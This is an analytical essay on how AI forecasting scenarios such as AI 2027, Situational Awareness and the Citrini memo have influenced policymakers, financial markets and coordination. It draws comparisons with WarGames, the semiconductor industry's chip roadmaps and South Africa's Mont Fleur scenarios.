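Both requests belong to the same programme as *AI 2040*. A scenario can make its author someone a Senate committee invites, and the author can then make the argument without the scenario. The ladder misses this effect. It is unclear how much *AI 2027* contributed to the invitation. Kokotajlo introduced himself first as a former OpenAI employee who had resigned over the company's conduct, and after that summer Hawley had good reason to want such a witness.

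If governments do slow AI down, it will also be hard to tell how much *AI 2040* contributed, because other people were asking for a slowdown in 2026. Kokotajlo told the senators that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Dean Ball, who signed an open letter on pacing, said most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's (quoted in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*). That is far milder than delaying superintelligence until 2040.

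The unusual proposals in *AI 2040* would make better evidence of its influence. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research made public and a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which countries could destroy one another's computing power. If an American or Chinese negotiator proposed both, it would be hard to believe that was a coincidence. A treaty that only limited computing power would be almost no evidence that its negotiators had read *AI 2040*.

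### Scenarios that governments commission

Governments have most openly used the AI scenarios that they helped to write. The British Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its first set, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". The office developed that set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. It prepared the 2026 set with the technology ministry and the AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced AI. It promotes the scenarios through briefings and workshops and wants departments to treat them as a shared baseline.

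This evidence is stronger than Vance's remark in that it describes officials working with the text, not only reading it. But the claim comes from the office that produced the scenarios and wants more departments to use them, and the main text of the 2026 report gives no example of a department that tested a policy against the scenarios and then changed it. One such example, showing the policy before and after, would be stronger evidence than any statement about demand.

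The scenarios contain no proposals for British officials to adopt. The office deliberately left out any new action by the British government so that departments could test their own policies against each future. But one of its key findings is that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm "without government intervention", so a civil servant who used the scenarios only to test policies would still have absorbed the view that the government ought to act.

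On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the five futures the participants discussed. In the mildest, AI stalls at about its present level. The others are a world with advanced but fragile AI systems, one with several rival superintelligences under human control, one with a single superintelligence under human control, and one where nobody controls the superintelligence.

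The workshop report, published in 2026, cites *AI 2027* among its examples of AI scenario studies, but *AI 2027* did not prompt the Canadian government to hold the workshop, which took place eight days before the scenario came out. The organisers were responding to the same progress in AI and the same expert warnings as Kokotajlo's team. They did know Amodei's essay, since the report uses its phrase "country of geniuses" to explain superintelligence.

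The organisers chose the five futures partly to draw attention to neglected risks, so the exercise was designed to set an agenda. The report recommends that governments prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and that no one anywhere develop them until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable. The authors note that the contents do not necessarily reflect the views of everyone who took part, so co-hosting the day does not mean the Canadian government has adopted the recommendations.

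It would be hard to find out what the officials took away from the workshop because it followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The rule probably made the discussion franker, but it also keeps anyone from matching an official's remarks to later decisions.

### How *WarGames* reached a presidential directive

The film *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war, has a traceable link to US policy. President Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983. According to Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* (2016), Reagan described the plot four days later at a White House meeting about missiles and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether something like it could really happen. Vessey told him a week later that the problem was much worse than he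 thought. After officials had produced memos and studies for more than a year, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers, in September 1984.

Each step in this chain can be tied to a date and a person. The White House kept a list of the films Reagan watched, and the government has declassified the directive. Most important, Reagan asked a named subordinate a question that he had to answer. The order of events is reliable, though the exact words depend on people's memories.

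Even in this case, the film explains only part of the result. Computer specialists had been warning about the problem since the 1960s, including Willis Ware, a RAND engineer whom the film's writers consulted. In August 1983, newspapers reported that a group of Milwaukee teenagers had broken into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film led the president to ask about the problem, but officials who had been waiting for that question decided what the directive should say. They gave the National Security Agency so much authority over civilian systems that Congress took some of it away in 1987.

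After reading *AI 2027*, Vance may similarly have asked an agency whether AI companies could lose control of their systems, but no account of such a request has come out. Under American law, the public can begin requesting a vice president's records five years after the administration ends, which for this one means 2034. The White House can withhold some records for longer. The lack of a public record in 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that the scenario had no effect.

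The comparison also shows that advocates should have proposals ready. If a story mainly raises a question, its effect on policy depends on whose proposals are available when an official asks. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, seems to have understood this. Its *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* used forecasts of approaching danger to support recommendations the group had already sent the Trump administration, chiefly national security audits of the most advanced AI systems.

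### Is *AI 2027* advocacy?

Critics charge that *AI 2027* is a policy argument in the form of a forecast. The outcome of its story depends on one committee vote, and readers can tell which way the committee should vote without being told. Some critics add that officials have drawn the opposite lesson from that choice. China is close behind in the story, so readers who fear China most may take it as a warning against falling behind.

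*AI 2027* is not "a recommendation or exhortation", according to its authors, and their account of how they wrote it supports them. They wrote the story one period at a time, from 2025 forward, until they reached an ending, then discarded it and wrote it again. They say they were not aiming at any particular ending. They reached the race ending first, and added the slowdown because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo called the work a "scenario forecast".

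*AI 2040* provides better support for the denial, because the team wrote it later and had no need to defend *AI 2027* in it. It describes the earlier scenario as predicting that a race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". So the team disliked even the ending in which people survive, since a tiny group ends up in command. When the team wanted to recommend something, it wrote a separate scenario, labelled it a recommendation, and built it around an agreement between the United States and China rather than one committee's vote. It would be odd for the team to hide a policy in the first document and then publish a quite different one under its members' own names.

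A forecast can steer readers even if its authors don't intend it to. A government can race to build AI or slow down, and either choice can end well or badly. *AI 2027* describes a race that ends in disaster and a slowdown that ends with humans in control. It leaves out the race that turns out fine because AI proves easy to control, and the slowdown that fails, perhaps because China takes the lead or because the extra months are not enough. The authors may well think these two outcomes less likely. But a reader who sees only the other two learns that the choice between racing and slowing down determines the outcome, which is a stronger claim than "slowing down would improve the odds".

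A pair of endings also conveys odds poorly. Suppose, with invented figures, that disaster follows a race 70% of the time and a slowdown 50% of the time. Slowing down would then be very valuable, though it would still fail half the time. A document with one story for each choice makes these odds look like 100% and 0%. An official deciding whether a slowdown is worth its downsides needs to know the 20-point difference, which the stories don't show.

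The denial seems right about the authors' intentions, but the critics are right that the document's form favours a conclusion. Vance, the most powerful person known to have read *AI 2027*, came away unsure about a pause because of China, which suggests that the form doesn't favour that conclusion very strongly.

### Do rival stories narrow the options?

Another criticism is that policy suffers from stories about AI, whichever side tells them. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three short manifestos. In one, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns that superintelligence will probably wipe out humanity. In another, the investor Marc Andreessen celebrates technology and treats regulation as an enemy of progress. In the third, the Distributed AI Research Institute, a group of critical AI scholars, sets out principles for research that serves marginalised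 communities, including the right to refuse to build harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev asked the same questions of three manifestos: what future each imagines, who wins and loses, what role technology plays, and how much people can still change. The manifestos differ on nearly everything, but each presents the future as more or less fixed unless people accept its remedy: a global "off switch" in the first, free markets in the second, and a shift of power to communities in the third. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that such stories can narrow the room for other approaches, and they prefer policies that governments keep adjusting as they see what AI does.

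This is convincing as a description of the manifestos, but much less convincing when extended to governments. Oldenburg and Papyshev find the same fatalism in laws and strategies around the world. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems into risk categories in advance, and a 2023 American executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, above which its rules applied. They think officials assumed in both cases that they could know the risks beforehand. But almost any law sorts cases in advance, and a computing threshold appeals to regulators because they can measure it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's text also dates from 2025, after both the order and the Act, so it could not have influenced them, though its much older ideas could have.

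Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how these ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Their evidence is that some policies share an assumption with some manifestos, which is weaker evidence of influence than an official repeating a phrase.

The paper does not cover scenarios, but its worry applies to them too, since a single detailed story could make one future feel settled. A possible reply comes from the AI Futures Project's "scenario scrutiny", which tests a policy by writing a detailed story in which it succeeds. If most proposals fail that test, losing some options is a gain, because those options would not have worked. The project notes that people seldom test their own proposals this way because it exposes problems, and seldom test a rival's because it is a lot of work for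 little reward. It says it tested its own plan first and compared it with four alternatives.

A story that its author can't finish does reveal something about the plan. But the people who judge whether a story is plausible bring their own assumptions, and a plan's supporters will usually find its story easier to complete. Scrutiny would narrow the options fairly only if people who disagree about AI examined one another's plans. The British and Canadian scenario sets avoid some of this problem because each gives officials five futures, although, as at Shell, whoever chose the futures also chose what to leave out.

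The 2025 House hearing is a small test of whether officials' options have narrowed. In one morning, members and witnesses discussed tracking devices for chips, a ban on Chinese models in government, a law requiring AGI to share human values, a classified programme to test for loss of control, outside verification of companies' safety standards, a tax on AI revenue and an agreement modelled on the Geneva Conventions. But nearly everyone who spoke about strategy agreed that the United States had to win. When Dusty Johnson, a Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety could slow the country down, Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, answered "Absolutely", while Clark argued that safety would help American companies sell their products. Even Beall, the witness most worried about superintelligence, promised that America would outcompete China before he suggested talking to it. Nobody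 proposed that the United States stop. The rivalry with China, which was the committee's reason for existing, had limited the discussion before anyone on the committee could have read *AI 2027*.

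## Do scenarios raise money and move markets?

Investors leave a better record than officials do. Prices move at known times, large funds have to file lists of their holdings, and a fund's backers sometimes identify themselves. But the record rarely shows why anyone bought or sold, which is the main difficulty with the case people cite most often, the Citrini memo.

### The Monday after the memo

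Citrini Research published its memo on Sunday 22 February 2026, when American stock markets were closed. Besides the 10.2% unemployment and the 38% fall in the S&P 500, it describes a worse case in which failing mortgages take the index down 57%, to about 3,500. Much of the memo's force comes from using real companies. ServiceNow, which sells business software, loses 18% of its value after clients lay off staff and cancel their software licences. DoorDash suffers because AI agents compare twenty delivery apps at once. Other agents avoid credit card fees, which hurts American Express most. Zendesk, which makes customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion loan.

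On Monday the Dow Jones fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, the S&P 500 fell 1% and the Nasdaq fell 1.1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Oninvest reported that software shares lost more than 4% and that banks had their worst day since April 2025. The Spokesman-Review called the S&P 500's fall modest and reported that the market rebounded on Tuesday. That day the S&P 500 was less than 2% below its level a month earlier, according to Lichtenberg's *People are getting fake news on their phones* (2026).

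Some of the largest falls probably had little to do with the memo. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reported that many stocks in the memo "tanked". His examples included American Express, KKR and Blackstone, which Van Geelen and Shah discuss, but also four companies they don't mention: IBM, which fell 13% in its worst day since 2000, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler, which each fell more than 9%.

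Investors may have applied the memo's argument to similar companies, but IBM also had bad news of its own. Anthropic had been promoting Claude as a way to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many banks and insurers still use on IBM mainframes, and CNBC covered this on the same Monday.

### What an event study would need

Economists estimate the effect of news on a share price with an event study. They first use earlier months to work out how the share usually moves with the market. They then predict what it should have done on the day of the news, and the difference between that prediction and what happened is the abnormal return:

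abnormal return = R − (α + β × Rₘ)

R is the share's return that day, Rₘ is the market's return, β is how strongly the share usually responds to the market and α is its usual drift. If an invented payments company has no drift and a β of 1.2, and its share falls 7% on a day when the market falls 1%, its abnormal return is −7% + 1.2%, or −5.8%. If the prediction is usually off by about 1.5 percentage points, a gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but the calculation doesn't show what caused it.

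According to *Event Studies*, a textbook chapter, a researcher can treat the result as the effect of one piece of news only if investors did not expect the news, no other news overlapped with it, and the prediction of the normal return is correct.

The second condition was far from met in February 2026. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman listed some of the other news. The Supreme Court had just struck down most of President Trump's tariffs, Trump had responded with new ones, the European Union had suspended consideration of its trade deal, and investors feared an American attack on Iran.

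The third condition is also doubtful. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025) argue in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* that the model behind the prediction is almost always wrong, which biases the usual estimates, especially in volatile periods. Software shares had already lost about $2 trillion of value in the preceding weeks, after new Claude features made investors doubt the companies' future.

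Even with better data, an event study couldn't show whether the memo caused the 1% fall in the S&P 500, because the method subtracts the market's movement. At most, it could show that some companies' shares fell by more than the market did.

Nobody appears to have published an event study of the memo. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) comes closest, measuring stock returns around Anthropic's COBOL news over three trading days, 23 to 25 February. Eight companies, including IBM, that sell services for old computer systems had an average abnormal return of −6.4%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies averaged −2.6%, with a standard error of 0.6 points.

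The second result is hard to explain by the COBOL news alone. As the paper notes, cheaper modernisation could save banks money, so the news gave investors little reason to sell bank shares. The memo did give them a reason, since it describes well-paid borrowers struggling with their mortgages, but the tariffs gave them one too.

Another problem is the paper's benchmark, which consists of seven software and infrastructure companies, including ServiceNow, the first big casualty in the memo. If the memo pushed software shares down, it lowered the benchmark too, and the comparison understates IBM's fall. The paper presents these findings as exploratory, which is fair.

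A researcher could do better by comparing the companies that Van Geelen and Shah wrote about with similar companies they left out. They published their list before the market opened, so they couldn't have chosen it after seeing which shares fell. The two groups would have to match closely, because Van Geelen and Shah picked companies they thought AI would hurt, and Anthropic's news would tend to hurt the same companies. Following both groups for several weeks would also help show whether any gap closed within days, which would look like a scare, or lasted, which would suggest that investors had changed their minds about the listed companies.

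It is reasonable to think that the memo pushed some shares down, but there is no good estimate yet of how much. Van Geelen himself told Bloomberg that investors were already worried about AI and that the memo gave them something to focus on. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times thought the market was "looking for an excuse to fall".

### Martians, and the reply from Citadel Securities

Krugman wrote that the memo may have played a role in the market's fall, and compared it with Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as breaking news. In both cases, he argued, the audience was already nervous, in 1938 because of the Depression and the approach of war. Media historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic over the broadcast. The press may have exaggerated the memo's effect too, since a market fall caused by science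 fiction makes a better story than another day of tariff news.

Citadel Securities, one of the largest firms that buy and sell shares to keep markets running, published a rebuttal by its strategist Frank Flight. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarised it on 26 February, two days after the rebound, so it can't explain why prices recovered. Flight pointed out that there were 11% more job advertisements for software engineers than a year before, and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He also argued that new technologies spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so AI's ability to improve itself does not mean companies will adopt it at a compounding rate.

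The main economic disagreement is about spending. The memo describes a spiral of layoffs and falling sales. Flight argued that higher productivity lowers prices, which lets consumers buy more, and that owners spend or invest their profits, so demand would collapse only if wages collapsed and owners' income went unspent. The economist Tyler Cowen similarly argued that if AI produces a flood of goods and earns its owners billions, somebody must be buying the goods.

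Krugman agreed, with one exception. If the people and firms that AI hurts are heavily in debt, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He saw no evidence for this, but much of the memo is about such debts, including loans to software companies and $13 trillion of mortgages. The best defense of the memo would focus on how fragile those debts are.

The dispute also depends on the price of computing power. In the memo, a company cuts its staff spending from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by $15 million. Flight thinks that replacing workers on that scale would take vastly more computing power than exists, and that the price of computing power would rise until some workers were cheaper than AI.

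### What the memo's authors stood to gain

Citrini sells investment research by subscription. PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk* reports that Van Geelen told Bloomberg that if he had expected the memo to move shares, "I wouldn't have made it free". The remark sounds candid, and it also fits Citrini's business, since a warning that moves prices is worth more to subscribers. Shah said the memo was meant to help prevent what it described.

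The publicity had some value. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis, which researches the chip industry, bought Citrini for an undisclosed price. Citrini then had about 260,000 subscribers, according to Dong's *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*. Without a count from just before the memo, we can't tell how many of them it attracted. Citrini had already built a reputation on early calls about AI and weight-loss drugs.

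Neither author is known to have profited from the fall itself. Van Geelen said that Citrini's model portfolio was not set up for a crisis like the one in the memo, according to Oninvest. Shah's investment firm, Lotus, looks more suspicious at first because its reported holdings fell from $180 million at the end of 2025 to $27 million at the end of March 2026, according to Blarkad's *Lotus Technology Management, LP*.

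These figures come from Form 13F, a quarterly list of holdings that large investment managers file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The form doesn't give sale dates, so Lotus may have sold in January, before the memo existed. It also leaves out short positions, which are bets that a share's price will fall. The filings therefore don't establish whether Lotus profited from the memo. An investor who sincerely expected AI to damage certain companies might also sell their shares and then explain why in public.

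### From *Situational Awareness* to a hedge fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is much clearer, because his fund has the same name as his essays. According to *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026), Situational Awareness LP began in late 2024 with about $225 million. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Aschenbrenner reportedly put in nearly everything he owned.

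| Date | Holdings on Form 13F |
|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $0.25 billion |
| End of September 2025 | $4.14 billion |
| End of March 2026 | $13.68 billion |
| End of September 2026 | $1.58 billion |

These totals are a poor guide to the fund's size. On Form 13F, a fund reports options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a set price, at the value of the underlying shares, although the options cost far less. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) put the fund at $1.5 billion in October 2025, although its 13F holdings at the end of September came to $4.14 billion. The form also leaves out private companies and most shares listed abroad.

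The fund's investments followed the reasoning in the essays. Aschenbrenner had argued that the race to superintelligence would need enormous amounts of computing power and electricity. Goldman (2026) reported in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* that by early 2026 the fund was investing in power companies and Bitcoin miners. Miners own sites with the large electricity connections that AI data centres need.

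The fund gained 439% after fees in the first half of 2026, according to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). When AI shares fell in July, it had reportedly borrowed so heavily that its positions were up to four times the size of its own money. At four times, a 25% fall in those positions would have wiped it out. Its lenders demanded more cash, and it sold most of its public holdings to Citadel, the hedge fund of Ken Griffin, who also founded Citadel Securities.

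BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports the fund's returns. An investment of $100 in January was worth $539 at the end of June and about $189 at the end of September. An investment of $100 at the end of June was worth $35 by the end of September and needs to gain 186% to break even.

The collapse did more visible damage than the Citrini memo. The trading firm Jane Street lost roughly $15 billion in July as the fund's troubles pushed prices down, according to a person who spoke to Fortune (2026). Falling prices had also caused those troubles. If this account is right, a scenario contributed to a large market movement by persuading investors to back a fund that later had to sell everything at once, without frightening anyone. The SEC has since sent subpoenas to banks about the fund's trading, though Fortune (2026) stresses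 that such an inquiry doesn't imply wrongdoing.

Aschenbrenner's views have not softened. On 24 November he sent investors a 167-page letter, two pages longer than *Situational Awareness*, that forecasts "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). He also expects 2027 to bring more AI progress than the previous three years combined, and thinks that more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 could end up with limited value (Xiaojing, 2026, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*). His evidence includes the claim that OpenAI's AI agents now do about eight days of work for each day a human researcher works, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The fund's largest private investment was in Anthropic, which has since gone public.

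### Belief, interest and advertising

All this is good evidence that Aschenbrenner believes what he wrote. Someone who only wanted to talk up AI shares would have sold them while others were buying, but he kept his own savings in the fund, with borrowed money on top, until lenders forced him out. A manager who takes a share of the profits and risks only clients' money might bet that way without much conviction.

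His results are weak evidence of whether he is right. The 439% gain shows that other investors came to value AI infrastructure more highly, which they could have done even if superintelligence were decades away. The 65% loss came from borrowing, which can cause a fund to run out of cash in July 2026 even if it is right about 2028.

The essays also advertised Aschenbrenner to investors. He was in his early twenties and had no public record as an investor, so *Situational Awareness* was one of the few things backers could judge him by. He may not have intended that, but he stood to benefit from the start, since Axios reported on his new firm in the month the essays came out. The backers might have known and trusted him anyway. Only they could say how much the essays mattered, though the materials he used to raise money would help show it.

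Unlike the original essays, the November letter comes from an author who now has a large fund to rebuild, and the fund does better if other people come to share his view.

### Do warnings help AI companies raise money?

Gary Marcus argues that documents like *AI 2027* help the companies they warn about. He called them "practically marketing materials for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic", which need investors to believe that AGI is close in order to raise enormous sums. He also said that stories from outside groups distract from the flaws in the companies' own claims.

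*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, by Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), offers a theory to support this charge. Ordinary hype fades when a product arrives and disappoints people. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can check it and the money keeps coming. Belsunces Gonçalves lists nine kinds of uncertainty that sustain it, including what AGI means, when it will arrive and whether it will kill everyone. On this account, fear sustains deep hype as well as hope does, because both make AGI seem inevitable and its makers important. The paper extends an older theory that promises attract the funding that helps to fulfil them.

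*AI 2027* fits the theory badly. Deep hype depends on vague dates, and the scenario dates almost everything, which is why critics could attack it so quickly. The theory also assumes that AGI is not technically feasible. If it is feasible, the same statements and investments could be ordinary investment in something difficult that people expect to work. Distinguishing deep hype from ordinary investment therefore requires separate evidence about the technology, and since 2025 that evidence has shifted against the paper's assumption.

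The obvious reply to Marcus is that Kokotajlo and his co-authors oppose the companies' race, as his Senate testimony made plain, and that everyone, including investors, dies in the race ending of *AI 2027*. This rules out the idea that they are knowingly advertising for the companies. The scenario may still help the companies, because an investor can accept the part about rapid progress and ignore the part about extinction, much as Vance took up the race with China.

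The timing of the largest deals counts against Marcus. Belsunces Gonçalves cites two of them. Microsoft announced its $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, 17 months before *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI's round of up to $40 billion came in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared, and investors don't negotiate a deal of that size in a few weeks. Belsunces Gonçalves's paper relies on public statements by AI leaders and does not measure how investors behaved. Supporting the charge against *AI 2027* would require a pitch to investors that uses the scenario, or an investor who says it changed their mind, and neither seems to be public.

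The best evidence for Marcus's view comes from Aschenbrenner, whose essays raised money for a fund that invested in Anthropic. The Citrini memo could also lead people to invest in AI. It describes a disaster for workers and banks, but one in which Nvidia still reports record revenue, so a reader who believed it might reasonably sell DoorDash shares and buy shares in chip companies.

### Who pays for the non-profits?

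In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI with $1 billion from a few rich donors. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports the accusation and the replies. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a halt to advanced AI. She traces much of their money to donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. The donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose organisation Open Philanthropy gave by far the most, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

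Not all of the money in Weiss-Blatt's total paid for stories about doom. The total covers efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, including technical research, some of which Open Philanthropy has funded at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bankman-Fried's share came before FTX collapsed in 2022, and so before *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* were published.

Sacks's evidence that the money changed public opinion is weak. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States, but the two countries differ in many other ways, including what their media may publish. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the extinction that the donors fear. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments rated immediate harms as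 more likely whatever they had read, which supports Adelstein's point. Open Philanthropy answered that technology has greatly improved human life but that AI also brings unprecedented risks, and said it supports nonpartisan work on managing them.

Adelstein also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people take it seriously. That is right, and the same reasoning applies to Sacks. His case against regulation isn't wrong just because his firm, Craft Ventures, invests in technology.

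Non-profits still have a financial interest in their work. The AI Futures Project's staff can do theirs only as long as somebody funds it, and a group that warns of danger may find it awkward to announce that the danger has passed. The project has at least moved its dates later when its estimates changed, which probably doesn't help it raise money. The accusation, as Roytburg reports it, was about hundreds of groups and did not single out *AI 2027*. Finding out whether a scenario raises money for its publisher would require a list of grants with dates. Grants made before publication reflect what donors already believed, so only an increase afterwards could be due to the scenario.

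## Do scenarios help people act together?

Donors, researchers, companies and governments often have to choose before they know what the others will do. A scenario that all of them have read may help them make matching choices, even if few of them believe it. Two ideas from game theory, the study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, explain how.

The economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Terminal, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called this kind of choice a focal point, which people choose without prior agreement because each expects the others to choose it. The date in a famous scenario could also become a focal point.

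The other idea is common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If a hundred officials each read a report in private, they all know what it says, but none of them can count on the others knowing. Reading it together, or seeing it on every front page, would let them count on that.

### How a published plan selects an outcome

Suppose a chipmaker and its machine supplier must each prepare for the next generation of chips, in either two years or three. The table gives invented profits, with the chipmaker's first.

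| | Supplier takes two years | Supplier takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| **Chipmaker takes two years** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| **Chipmaker takes three years** | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each company does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, outcomes in which neither company gains by changing its choice alone. Each gets 4 if both hurry and 3 if both take three years, but a chipmaker that hurries alone gets nothing, because its new factory has no machines. If it thinks the supplier will hurry with probability p, it expects 4p from hurrying and 2p + 3(1 − p) from taking three years, so hurrying is better only if p is above 60%. If each company thinks the other is as likely to hurry as not, both take three years.

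Now suppose a trade association publishes a plan for the whole industry to move in two years. The profits in the table stay the same, but each company has a reason to expect the other to follow the plan. Once each thinks the other is more than 60% likely to follow it, both hurry, even if neither thinks the plan was a good forecast.

The plan also has to be public. If the association sends it by private letter, and each company thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other received one, p cannot be above 50%, because a company without a letter has no reason to hurry. Both companies may still take three years, even though both have the letter.

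People can't use a plan to coordinate on an outcome that isn't an equilibrium. If a company that took three years while the other hurried earned 5 instead of 2, it would earn more by taking three years, whatever the other did.

### Moore's law and the chip roadmap

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling regularly. He came to think that his law "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted by van Gerven in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*). In *Establishing Moore's Law*, Mollick (2006) calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.

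From 1992 the American chip industry built Moore's law into shared plans called roadmaps. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, describe how this worked at SEMATECH, the industry research consortium that Spencer ran. About 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days and worked out what each part of chipmaking would need over the next 15 years. Companies used the result to plan development, and the government used it to set research funding.

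For the 1994 edition, the organisers assumed that chips would keep becoming four times as complex every three years. Many experts doubted it, but nobody could agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept Moore's law. The familiar number served as a focal point, partly because the doubters had no equally obvious number to replace it.

It is less clear that the roadmap sped up progress. *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (Flamm, 2009) describes how SEMATECH set out to cut the time between chip generations from three years to two. The 1994 roadmap still assumed about three years, and the industry beat it by a year. The next roadmap, in 1997, adopted the two-year pace. So the dates published in 1994 did not cause the acceleration, though the 1997 dates may have helped sustain it. Flamm, who had helped shape government policy on SEMATECH, thinks the coordination mattered, but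 adds that intensifying global competition would also have pushed companies to hurry.

Companies then found it hard to slow down from the faster pace. Some people in the industry repeatedly called for a slower one, which would have made it easier to recover the huge cost of each generation. But no company wanted to slow down when its rivals would probably keep going.

### The Mont Fleur scenarios

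In September 1991, 22 South Africans met at the Mont Fleur conference centre, near Cape Town, to imagine their country's next ten years. The white minority government had released Nelson Mandela the year before, but nobody knew whether white rule would end peacefully. The group included politicians, trade unionists, academics and business people, some of whom had been bitter opponents. Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios* (1992) reprints their work with a later introduction by Adam Kahane, the Shell planner who ran the meetings.

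Over three meetings the group cut 30 stories to four. In "Ostrich" the government refuses to negotiate with the majority. In "Lame Duck" a settlement leaves the new government too weak to act. In "Icarus" a popular government spends too much and the economy crashes. In "Flight of the Flamingos" the country grows slowly and together. The group agreed on "Flight of the Flamingos" partly by ruling out the other three.

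A national newspaper printed the stories, and the participants presented them around the country. People began using the scenarios' names. A preacher urged a congregation to be Flamingos, a caller to a rural radio station worried about a Lame Duck, and President F. W. de Klerk declared, "I am not an Ostrich." These remarks make sense only to an audience that already knows the stories, so they are good evidence that the scenarios had become common knowledge, at least among many South Africans.

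*Transformative Scenario Planning* (Kahane, 2012) claims that the Mont Fleur project also affected policy. One participant, Mosebyane Malatsi, belonged to the Pan-Africanist Congress (PAC), which was still committed to armed struggle. When its leaders asked why there was no scenario of a successful revolution, Malatsi invited them to tell a convincing one, and nobody could. The PAC later gave up its arms and joined the election. Malatsi said that Mont Fleur had influenced its policies "directly or indirectly". Trevor Manuel, a participant who became finance minister, said there was "not a straight line" from Mont Fleur to the government's cautious economic policy, but that a fair amount of the policy went back to it.

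Nobody in government has credited an AI scenario so directly. But the testimony about Mont Fleur is still ambiguous, because the participants may already have held the views they later traced to the meetings. Bond, a critic from the left, writes in *Social Contract Scenarios* that the economic department of Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), began moving towards free-market policies when Manuel took charge of it in 1990, the year before the first meeting. Bond calls Mont Fleur a contest "rigged from the start" against the Icarus scenario.

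South Africans had also heard similar warnings from the mining company Anglo American, which presented its own scenarios to at least 25,000 people in the 1980s. Galer (2004), in *Scenarios of change in South Africa*, leaves open whether any of these projects helped build a political consensus, and notes that the main study of Mont Fleur's influence relied mostly on interviews with participants. Mont Fleur probably gave opponents a shared vocabulary and some trust in one another, but whether it changed economic policy is much less certain.

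### Playing out *AI 2027*

Tabletop exercises like those that informed *AI 2027* are the AI counterpart to the Mont Fleur meetings. The AI Futures Project says on its *About Us* page that it has run its exercise more than 30 times. Each run takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Play starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it, because the team considers this the last point in the story that is anywhere near a robust prediction. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

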